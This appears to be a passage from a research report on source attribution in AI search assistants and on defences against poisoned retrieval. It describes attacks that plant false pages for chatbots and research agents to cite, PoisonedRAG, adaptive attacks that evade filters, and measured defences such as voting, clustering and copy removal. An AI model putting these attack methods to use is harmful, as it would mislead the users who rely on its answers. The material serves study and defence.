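For a typical question about current affairs with five search results, Gemini had a 70.3% chance of leaving a gap and an expected gap of 3.04 pages, or about 4.3 pages when it left any out. Sonar had a 99.3% chance and an expected gap of 3.12 pages. Sonar's gap was larger in ordinary use because it usually visited ten pages instead of five.

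GPT-4o seems much better, with an expected gap of 0.18, but Strauss and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's logs. About 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited were missing from its log of visited pages, which suggests that the log was incomplete. Newer tests by Chen and Koudas support this explanation. OpenAI's interface listed the pages found in those tests, and the average gap was 23 pages. However, many of those pages may have been irrelevant, whereas Strauss and colleagues assumed that each company had already removed irrelevant pages from its log.

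Gemini's 92% should also be read with some caution, because the study counted links and numbered references in the text of an answer, but Google's developer interface supplies links in a separate record. A product built on Gemini could have shown sources that the study didn't count.

Citation counts have changed since then, but not in a consistent direction. Between June and September 2026, Chen and Koudas found an average of 10.1 cited pages in Gemini's answers and 2.0 in ChatGPT's, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. *Synthetic Sources?*, which examined 2,848 responses to questions about politics, health and the environment, found an average of 14.7 sources per answer for ChatGPT, 7.9 for Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini. The two teams asked different questions, and Chen and Koudas used small models.

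Strauss and colleagues compared pairs of models answering the same question and calculated how many extra citations each model gave for every extra page it visited. The result ranged from 0.19 to 0.45 and varied far more among models from the same company than between companies, so a company's name is a poor guide to how well a particular product credits its sources. The researchers conclude that crediting sources is mostly a design choice.

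Leaving a page uncredited matters little if the page added nothing to the answer. But for Karneth bronze, the blog is the only page that shows the figure was a guess. If the answer linked only to the encyclopedia entry and the trade news story, readers would see where the number appeared but not the reason to doubt it.

### Links that don't support the sentence

A model often combines information from several pages in one sentence. It might write that Karneth bronze is a copper-tin-bismuth alloy that melts at 924 °C, well above ordinary tin bronzes, and add two links. The first could lead to the encyclopedia entry, and the second to a metallurgy handbook that gives melting points for tin bronzes but never mentions Karneth bronze. Each link supports part of the sentence, but a reader would probably think both support the 924 °C figure.

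In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang carried out the first major audit of whether chatbots' citations support their answers, testing Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human judges found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence beside them. All four products have since changed or disappeared, so the figures describe only the versions tested.

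The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and significant sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% (AIB, *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*).

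Gemini accounted for much of the total. According to the EBU and BBC, 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three must have averaged about 17%. The journalists may have been strict because their organizations want credit for their reporting, but that wouldn't explain the difference between Gemini and the other assistants.

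These assistants improved during 2025. ASIS International reports that the share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's February study to 37% in the later one. Most other audits can't be compared to show a trend, because some count sentences, some count whole answers, and some count correctly identified articles. Even in 2026, the audits of Google's AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues and by Agnoli and colleagues differed widely in how many statements they found unsupported.

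Audits of source quality measure whether a source is credible, not whether it supports the claim it's cited for. Martinez cites a 2026 study by Vykopal and colleagues in which 71.4% to 86.3% of an assistant's sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. A metallurgy handbook is credible, but that doesn't make it evidence about Karneth bronze. Martinez also notes that *Synthetic Sources?* couldn't extract text from 27.1% of the cited addresses, because the pages were inaccessible, gone, or not text. Some of these were presumably videos that a person could still watch, but a reader can't check a page that no longer exists.

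### How a guess becomes an established fact

People who copy a claim often drop the warning that came with it, so the blogger's doubts about 924 °C can disappear before the claim reaches any model. Jiao and colleagues documented ten real cases of circular reporting, including a false story about who invented the butterfly stroke. In each case, archives preserve an unsourced Wikipedia edit older than every page repeating the claim. In six of them, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had copied from it. One of the original edits had a "citation needed" tag, which the copies left out.

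A warning about a weak claim works well if pages that copy the claim also keep the warning. When every page in a set kept it, neither GPT-4o-mini nor Claude Haiku presented any of 30 weak claims as established. When GPT-4o-mini had only copies that stated the claims confidently, without the warning, it presented most of the claims as established.

A warning can also get lost inside the AI system. In research agents, one model often reads the pages and passes a summary to another, which writes the answer. Jiao and colleagues tested this handoff with the 100 weakly sourced claims in LaunderBench. Each model read the five pages about a claim, wrote a short briefing for a "teammate", and labeled the evidence as independent, weak or circular. The same model then wrote the final answer without seeing the pages, using either the briefing alone or the briefing and the label.

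| Model | Weak origins labelled correctly | Called established, briefing only | Called established, briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 |

GPT-4o identified nearly every weak origin, but its briefings seldom made the weakness clear enough to affect the answer. Attaching the label reduced the number of claims it described as established from 76 to 3.

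Jiao and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the judgment is lost in the handoff and not in the model. GPT-4o called 72 of the same claims established when it read the pages and answered directly, and the handoff made this only slightly worse. The label seems to have helped mainly because it forced the model to rate the evidence, then put that rating where the next step would use it.

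The label affected the four models' answers so strongly that its accuracy was crucial. With labels from Claude Opus, which were all correct, the models called none of the weak claims established and accepted every well-supported one. With labels from a less accurate model, they called a claim established in 159 of the 164 cases where the label was wrong. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a machine-readable record. When Opus wrote its own account of how well-grounded each claim was, the models still rejected all the weak claims, but they also failed to accept 40 of 384 well-supported ones. Opus had added extra doubts to some of these accounts.

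People make the same mistake when they pass findings on to others. Mehri and colleagues admit that this happened with one of their own studies. The study noted, as a limitation, that Perplexity's "search results" were identical to its citations in every response. Later documents inside their company left out this limitation and cited the study as evidence that Perplexity reveals what it retrieves.

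### Why outsiders struggle to measure the loss

Researchers can measure how often answers fail to show where a claim came from only if they know which pages the model read. Mehri and colleagues looked for that information in responses they captured from four products in July 2026.

| Product | Responses | Pages in the fullest list | Pages in that list but not credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Sonar | 77 | 1,150 | 0 |
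| Gemini | 179 | 741 | 0 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1,710 | 10,125 | No separate list |
| ChatGPT | 180 | 1,481 | 1,476 |

By Strauss and colleagues' formula, Perplexity and Gemini would have an attribution gap of zero in these responses, compared with median gaps of five and four in 2025. The companies may have started crediting every page, or they may have stopped disclosing the uncredited ones. The responses don't show which, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better attribution.

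ChatGPT's list has the opposite problem. Its answers cited 604 addresses, but only five of them were in the "search results" that came with the answers, so the list can't include every page ChatGPT chose from. In Chen and Koudas's tests, every cited page was also in the search results. They used OpenAI's developer interface, whereas Mehri and colleagues collected answers from the consumer product through an outside data provider.

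Random variation makes the loss even harder to detect. When Mehri and colleagues repeatedly captured the same AI Overviews, 46% of the websites listed one time were missing the next. After allowing for random differences between answers, they estimated that only about 4% had really dropped out of the set Google was using. They hadn't finished reviewing that estimate, but it suggests that a link to the Karneth blog could vanish from one answer and return in another even if Google's set hadn't changed.

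Looking only at listed pages can also introduce collider bias, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Suppose a page can be listed either because the model relied on it or because the answer's format has room for many links, and that these two reasons are unrelated. If the model didn't rely on a listed page, the format is probably why it was listed. Among listed pages, reliance and a link-heavy format will therefore seem negatively related, even though they are unrelated in general.

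Mehri and colleagues calculate its size in a simple model. Let β be the true effect of reliance on whether the answer quotes a page prominently, γ the effect of the format, and σ² the amount of random noise in the list. A study that adjusts for whether a page is listed will estimate

β − γ / (1 + σ²)

If β is 0.5, γ is 1 and there is no noise, the estimate is −0.5. Researchers would conclude that relying on a page makes the answer less likely to quote it, when it actually makes quoting more likely. Collecting more answers leaves the error unchanged, and recording the list more precisely makes it larger, because the bias is greatest when σ² is zero. Real products don't follow this model exactly, so the formula illustrates a possible error but can't be used to calculate the error in existing studies.

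### Whether readers check for themselves

Links in an answer let readers check its claims, but few people click on them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. The participants made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to those pages.

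People also clicked on ordinary results less often when a page had an overview, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an overview and 16% of visits without. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the search's wording and each person's habits, although the study can't prove that the overviews caused them.

The 1% figure is probably a little low. Chapekis and colleagues collected the overviews in April, up to six weeks after the searches, and recorded no more than three links from each. AI Overview links change often. In one of the panels run by Mehri and colleagues, two identical requests on the same day shared only about two-thirds of their cited addresses. So the study would have missed some clicks on sources that people saw in March. But even if it missed half of all clicks on sources, the true rate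 would be only 2%.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates rarely opened the sources even when asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking. Low stakes may therefore not be the only reason people skip the links. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, and the chatbots date from July 2025, but the result fits the Pew data.

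Even a reader who clicks the link may not learn where the figure came from. The encyclopedia entry on Karneth bronze gives the same figure as fact, and the reader must follow that page's citation to reach the blog. If one reader in 100 clicks the first link and one in ten of those clicks the second, only one in 1,000 will learn that the figure was a guess.

Links are still useful because every audit of whether citations support an answer needs them, and because one journalist who traces a false claim can warn many other people. But the warning may not reach everyone who got the answer in a private chat, where there is no public page to correct.

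A better interface can help people who do want to check. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, built one for answers about scientific papers. It splits a sentence into separate claims and counts the passages that support or contradict each one. It distinguishes papers with their own evidence from papers that cite someone else's, and readers can open the cited paper's evidence without leaving the answer. For Karneth bronze, such an interface could show that four of the five pages had no evidence of their own, and display the blogger's guess beside them.

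Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes with this interface and ten with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. After each session, they rewrote a claim from memory to match the evidence. An outside doctoral student, who didn't know which interface they had used, graded the rewritten claims, which averaged 4.00 with the new interface and 2.87 with the chatbot. The students also correctly recalled 51% of the test evidence with the new interface and 17% with the chatbot, but the researchers had chosen the test items while using the new interface, which gave it an advantage.

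The students were told to review the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that more people would check. They were also used to reading papers, which list their references in a standard way. Ordinary web pages often copy without citing anything, and the software was unreliable at telling direct from secondhand evidence even in papers.

### What disclosure would settle

Strauss and colleagues propose that AI companies release a standard record of each search, listing the queries, the pages retrieved, how the system ranked them and which ones the answer cited. Each page would have a fixed identifier, such as a code computed from its address, and a relevance score. Existing monitoring software can produce such records, so the researchers think the main obstacle is persuading companies to agree on a standard and release the data.

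With that record, outsiders could calculate the attribution gap directly and check whether the pages a company credited were a fair selection of those its model had read. They could also tell whether a planted page never reached the model or reached it without affecting the answer. This would let researchers separate the two factors in the formula for P(M), which they can now do only with some developer tools. Mehri and colleagues would no longer have to infer what a product had read from a list written along with the answer.

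Website owners can already supply part of the information about where a chatbot's claims came from. If a chatbot opens a page while preparing an answer, the site's server logs the visit. But only some owners may agree to share their logs, and some chatbots use stored copies instead of opening the page.

Even a complete record would not show how much a page influenced the answer, only that the model received it. Someone would still have to read each page to check whether it supported the sentence. The record also would not show which pages had copied from others. Copies at different addresses would have different identifiers, and a code computed from the text would match identical copies but miss a paraphrase. If the search never returned the Karneth blog, the record would list four retrieved pages that agree on 924 °C. An auditor would have to open those pages and follow their citations to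 find the blog, which would not work if the pages had copied the number without citing it.

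## Which defences work, and what they cost

A full search record would help an auditor find a planted claim after a chatbot has repeated it, while defences try to prevent the chatbot from repeating it at all. Some keep the page containing the claim away from the model, which lowers P(E). Others make the model less likely to repeat the claim after retrieving the page, which lowers P(M | E). Most also discard some honest pages or true claims, so evaluating a defence requires measuring this loss as well as how well it stops attacks.

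### Choosing which sites to search

The simplest defence is to block sites where anyone can post. This defeats Zhang and colleagues' attack on deep-research agents, because the agent never retrieves the altered page. To measure the drawbacks, they blocked eight user-generated domains in Co-STORM's searches and repeated all 176 of their questions. Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the missing pages. It retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9.

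The paper's abstract says that blocking degrades the reports, but a grading model's average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers explain that this score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, so it could easily miss the loss of first-hand advice, such as how somebody got Comcast to cancel a subscription. Blocking would probably degrade OmniThink's reports more, because it reads fewer pages and gets a larger share of them from user-generated sites. A blocklist also misses hacked sites and any public forum that isn't on it.

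A milder rule would cap the number of pages from any one website. This would stop a publisher from filling the model's context with 20 posts on Sohu, but it wouldn't affect one altered Reddit thread or ten posts on ten sites. It would also discard good pages when one site had several. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a cap, and its effect on planted claims hasn't been measured.

AI search tools could also wait before using new pages, which would give moderators time to delete false ones. Like the cap, this is untested. Doubao cited the Chinese vendor's made-up technique about an hour after the posts appeared, so even a one-day wait would have delayed that citation. The rule would also have to cover new comments on old threads. Its value depends on how fast moderators delete false posts. If they deleted half of the remaining ones each week, a two-week wait would keep out three-quarters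 of them. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long planted posts survive, and the hoax articles on Chinese Wikipedia lasted more than a decade. A wait would also hold back honest reports of breaking news, prolonging the information gaps in which rumors spread.

### Reranking and screening

Reranking can make answers more accurate as well as safer. In tests by Yang and colleagues on Natural Questions, one reranker raised accuracy without an attack from 33.4% to 37.4%, and another raised it to 41.4%. Both rerankers also cut PoisonedRAG's success rate by more than half, although an attack designed for rerankers reversed much of that reduction.

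An operator could have a language model check each retrieved page for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimated that checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to an agent's model calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. They did not estimate how many planted pages the checks would catch. A small specialized classifier would need less computing power, but the labelled examples to train one don't exist yet. It might also discard honest posts that happen to recommend a product.

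The researchers tested filters based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text's words are to a language model. Such filters catch some laboratory attacks because those produce garbled text. But the 300 snippets with planted text read more smoothly than 300 genuine ones, so a filter for odd wording would have kept the planted snippets and removed real people's posts. Even if the filter treated smooth text as suspicious, the best of three versions would rank a planted snippet as more suspicious than a genuine one only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

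Checking the finished report didn't work either. Co-STORM's altered reports had an average similarity of 0.86 to the clean reports on the same questions, higher than the 0.72 between clean reports on related questions. The attack changes only a small part of a report, so the report's general style and content won't reveal the manipulation.

### Showing the model one report per copy chain

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* describes how to defend against repetition by changing the evidence instead of the model. A detector links articles that seem to copy one another into a copy chain, and the model sees only the earliest article in each chain. To test the defence, the researchers inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and recorded which claims phi4 and Llama 3.2 accepted.

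| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in copied articles | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

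The last row shows the drop in true claims accepted. For phi4 the drop was small, at 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 it was about 10 points, or nearly a third of the true claims it had accepted before, because repetition had also been making it more likely to accept true claims.

The 9% and 7% figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers had found those copied articles with the same text detector. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem. In both cases, the models read only the outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim, so the test doesn't show how they would judge whole articles.

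Exact copies are fairly easy to find. The text detector scores two articles by the overlap (Jaccard similarity) between their runs of five consecutive words. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. But changing one word changes every run that contains it, so a rewording can keep all the facts and almost none of the runs. The typical score for phi4's rewordings was 0.04, far below the detector's threshold of 0.6. Embeddings, which compare meaning, do better on rewordings, but they may also link articles by reporters who covered the same event independently.

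The researchers therefore looked for new names. A reporter who covers an event independently usually adds another witness, place or figure, whereas a rewording mostly keeps the original ones. Let E(o) be the set of names, dates, numbers and quotations in the older article, and E(r) the set in the later one. Then

novelty = items in E(r) that are not in E(o) / all items in E(r)

If the later article has ten such items and eight are also in the older one, its novelty is 0.2. The test treats any score below 0.4 as a sign of copying. It caught 91% of phi4's rewordings and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When phi4 added invented names and figures, the test caught 74%. It is worse at finding dependence in general than at finding machine-made rewordings. It caught only 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their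 own.

Colluding sources nearly always escape both detectors. If two sites agree to make the same false claim but each writes its own article with its own details, neither article is a copy. The detectors linked only five of 513 such cases. Catching the rest would take outside evidence, such as who owns the sites or how close together they published.

A detector also has to catch nearly every copy, because one miss gives the model a second apparent source. If it catches each of ten copies 92% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%. In practice, the misses clustered, which helped the defender. The novelty test missed 6% of plain rewordings. If those misses had been independent, 46% of sets of ten would have had at least one, but only 15% did.

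Removing copies helps little when a model accepts the first report it reads. In a simulation in the same paper, removing them lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of copied lies only from 75% to 65%.

### Answering from each page separately

Voting methods limit how much any one page can influence the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved pages into groups and has the model answer from each group alone. A planted page can then spoil only its own group's answer. One version counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, then writes a final answer from the keywords that appear in enough of them.

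A simplified example shows what such a vote can guarantee. Suppose the system retrieves ten pages and gives each one vote. Without an attack, seven support the right answer and three are irrelevant. Each planted page replaces an honest one in the results, and in the worst case the pages that support the right answer are replaced first.

| Planted pages | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the planted answer |
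|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |

The right answer is certain to win against up to three planted pages. Four can beat it, even though the other six of the ten pages are genuine, because three of those six contain nothing useful. A majority of planted pages always wins the vote. In a data void there may be no useful pages, so a single planted page wins by one vote to none. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, noting that even a person couldn't reliably work out the right answer from such pages alone.

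For some questions, RobustRAG can guarantee mathematically that the answer will stay right whatever an attacker writes on a given number of pages. The share of questions with this guarantee is called the certified accuracy. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38% with one planted page in ten. Standard RAG answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no certified accuracy. RobustRAG reduced the success rates of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%. The tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are all now old models.

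Answering from each group separately takes more model calls, and a model given only one group can't combine facts from different groups. Keywords also lose much of the pages' content, which is a particular problem for long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using the separate answers only to choose pages. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, so ten pages need 45 checks. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives those pages to the model in full. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages.

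If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, this method removes all the planted pages as long as they make up less than half of the pages. With ten pages, it can handle four planted ones. If six planted pages agree, they form the largest consistent set, and the system discards the four honest pages. A second proof allows for some checking errors, but it applies only when at most one-fifth of the pages are planted, and it guarantees a high chance of success only when the total number of pages is large. The researchers' checker was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one.

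Both proofs assume that planted answers contradict honest ones. This is reasonable for questions like when a town was founded, but a post praising an invented brunch place doesn't contradict one praising a real place. Shen and colleagues' method also uses search rank to break ties, because they consider high positions hard for an attacker to reach. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. Popular threads are a reason for caution, because an attacker who adds a false comment to one benefits from the rank that other people's posts gave it.

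Neither method checks whether the pages are independent. Six reprints of one mistaken news agency story would get six votes, so a system that uses voting should remove copies before counting votes.

### Treating agreement as a warning sign

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, make the opposite assumption to the voting methods. Planted pages that support the same false answer tend to resemble each other more closely than honest pages do, so close agreement may be a sign of manipulation. GuardRAG retrieves ten pages instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and groups the rest by the similarity of their embeddings. It gives every group of at least three pages a score, which is roughly

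suspicion = relevance to the question × log(group size + 1) / average distance from the group's center

GuardRAG then deletes the group with the highest score. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B writing the answers.

| Defence | Three planted pages | Five planted pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 77% |
| RobustRAG | 33% | 62% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 18% | 48% |
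| GuardRAG | 3% | 6% |

Each defence started with ten candidate pages, and the two voting methods became much less effective as the share of planted pages rose towards half. GuardRAG's developers ran the comparison themselves, using an older attack that was not designed to evade their defence.

GuardRAG was also tested against adaptive attacks. Splitting five planted pages into two dissimilar groups hardly helped the attacker, who succeeded 6% of the time with GuardRAG and 76% without it. An attacker who could use feedback from the defence to choose pages succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without GuardRAG.

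GuardRAG's main drawback is that it can also delete accurate pages that agree closely. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct pages to the results, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, because the filter removed many of the pages that supported the right answer. News coverage could cause the same problem, since many outlets retell the same story accurately. The filter also ignores groups of fewer than three pages, so it doesn't protect against a single planted page.

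*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces another filter, TRACE, which measures how strongly each word on a page affects the model's probability of starting an answer. TRACE looks for highly influential phrases that recur on several pages, then repeats the measurement with each phrase as the expected answer. If influential words still recur, it raises an alert. These words often include the planted answer, which investigators can then search for.

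In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three honest pages directly supported the right answer, although this test had only 17 questions. Even 13% would be a problem in ordinary use. If 100 of every 100,000 questions were under attack, TRACE would catch 88 of them and raise about 13,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real.

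Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE as a first check before closer investigation, not as an automatic block. It is fast enough for that, taking about 1.2 seconds per question with Llama 3.1, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics, which asks a language model to examine the pages. But TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, which outsiders don't have for commercial chatbots. The researchers also say it isn't designed for attacks that use a single planted page.

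### Training a model to ignore repetition

Filters leave the model as gullible as before. Schuster and colleagues instead trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer as if it had seen each table only once. A frozen copy of the original model served as a teacher. The teacher read two conflicting tables, and the model in training read the same tables both as they were and with one repeated. Training minimized

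loss = 0.2 × D(no repetition) + 0.8 × D(with repetition)

where D measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities are from the teacher's answer without repetition. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second penalizes it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

When this training was combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, in tests where a government source competed with a repeated table that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When a government source competed with social media, the effect fell by 78.3%, and the model's preference for the government source grew from 3.4 points to 9.1. Training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement extended to source types not used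 in training.

In the first comparison, the method weakened a useful preference by more than a quarter, and a company would also have to train each model it uses. A larger uncertainty is whether the method works on real pages. The repeated tables were identical, so deleting duplicates would also have worked, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would recognize a paraphrase or still give proper weight to independent evidence.

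### Giving the model a verdict on its sources

A system can also tell the answering model how well supported a claim is. In LaunderBench, Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini increasingly direct help in judging 30 weakly sourced claims. The model made poor use of a map showing which pages cited which, and still presented 22 of the claims as established. A list of the original sources reduced the number to six, and an explicit verdict on the type of evidence reduced it to zero.

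Labels from GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model, worked as well on the weak claims as those from Claude Opus. But in the handoff test, answering models also followed wrong labels almost every time, so a labelling mistake could lead them to present a weak claim as established or suppress a true one.

LaunderBench supplies the connections between pages, but a real system would first have to use links, dates and shared wording to work out who copied whom, and any of these may be missing or misleading. Jiao and colleagues didn't test labels against pages written to deceive the labelling model, such as a planted article that cites an invented interview.

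### Matching defences to the four views

Each view of the problem favors a different defence.

| If the main cause is | The best-matched defences are | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The volume of pages | Copy removal, a cap per website, GuardRAG | Colluding sites with different articles |
| Gaps in the web | Declining to answer, requiring a second independent source | Colluding sources |
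| The choice of website | Blocking user-generated sites, a wait for new posts | Hacked sites, false posts that moderators miss |
| Weak ranking or judgment | Reranking, training, source verdicts | Attacks designed for the reranker, claims with a wrong verdict |

Most defences that compare pages are designed for coordinated campaigns and help much less against one false sentence on a page that a chatbot already reads. Copy removal looks for duplicates, GuardRAG for groups of pages and TRACE for recurring phrases, and a single false sentence creates none of these. Voting can outweigh that page on a factual question, but it is less useful for recommendations, where several answers can be right. Of these measures, only blocking the whole site reliably stops the attack, but it also removes the site's honest posts.

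Data voids are harder to defend against, because a filter can't recover honest pages that don't exist. A system could reject any claim that isn't supported by two separate copy chains. In the test with real news articles, that rule let through only 1% of copied lies and 10% of reworded ones, but 99% of lies from colluding sources. It also rejected half of the true claims, because the researchers had given half of them only one source. The share of true claims on the web that have only one source is unknown, but it is probably highest for local news and obscure subjects, where data voids are also most common.
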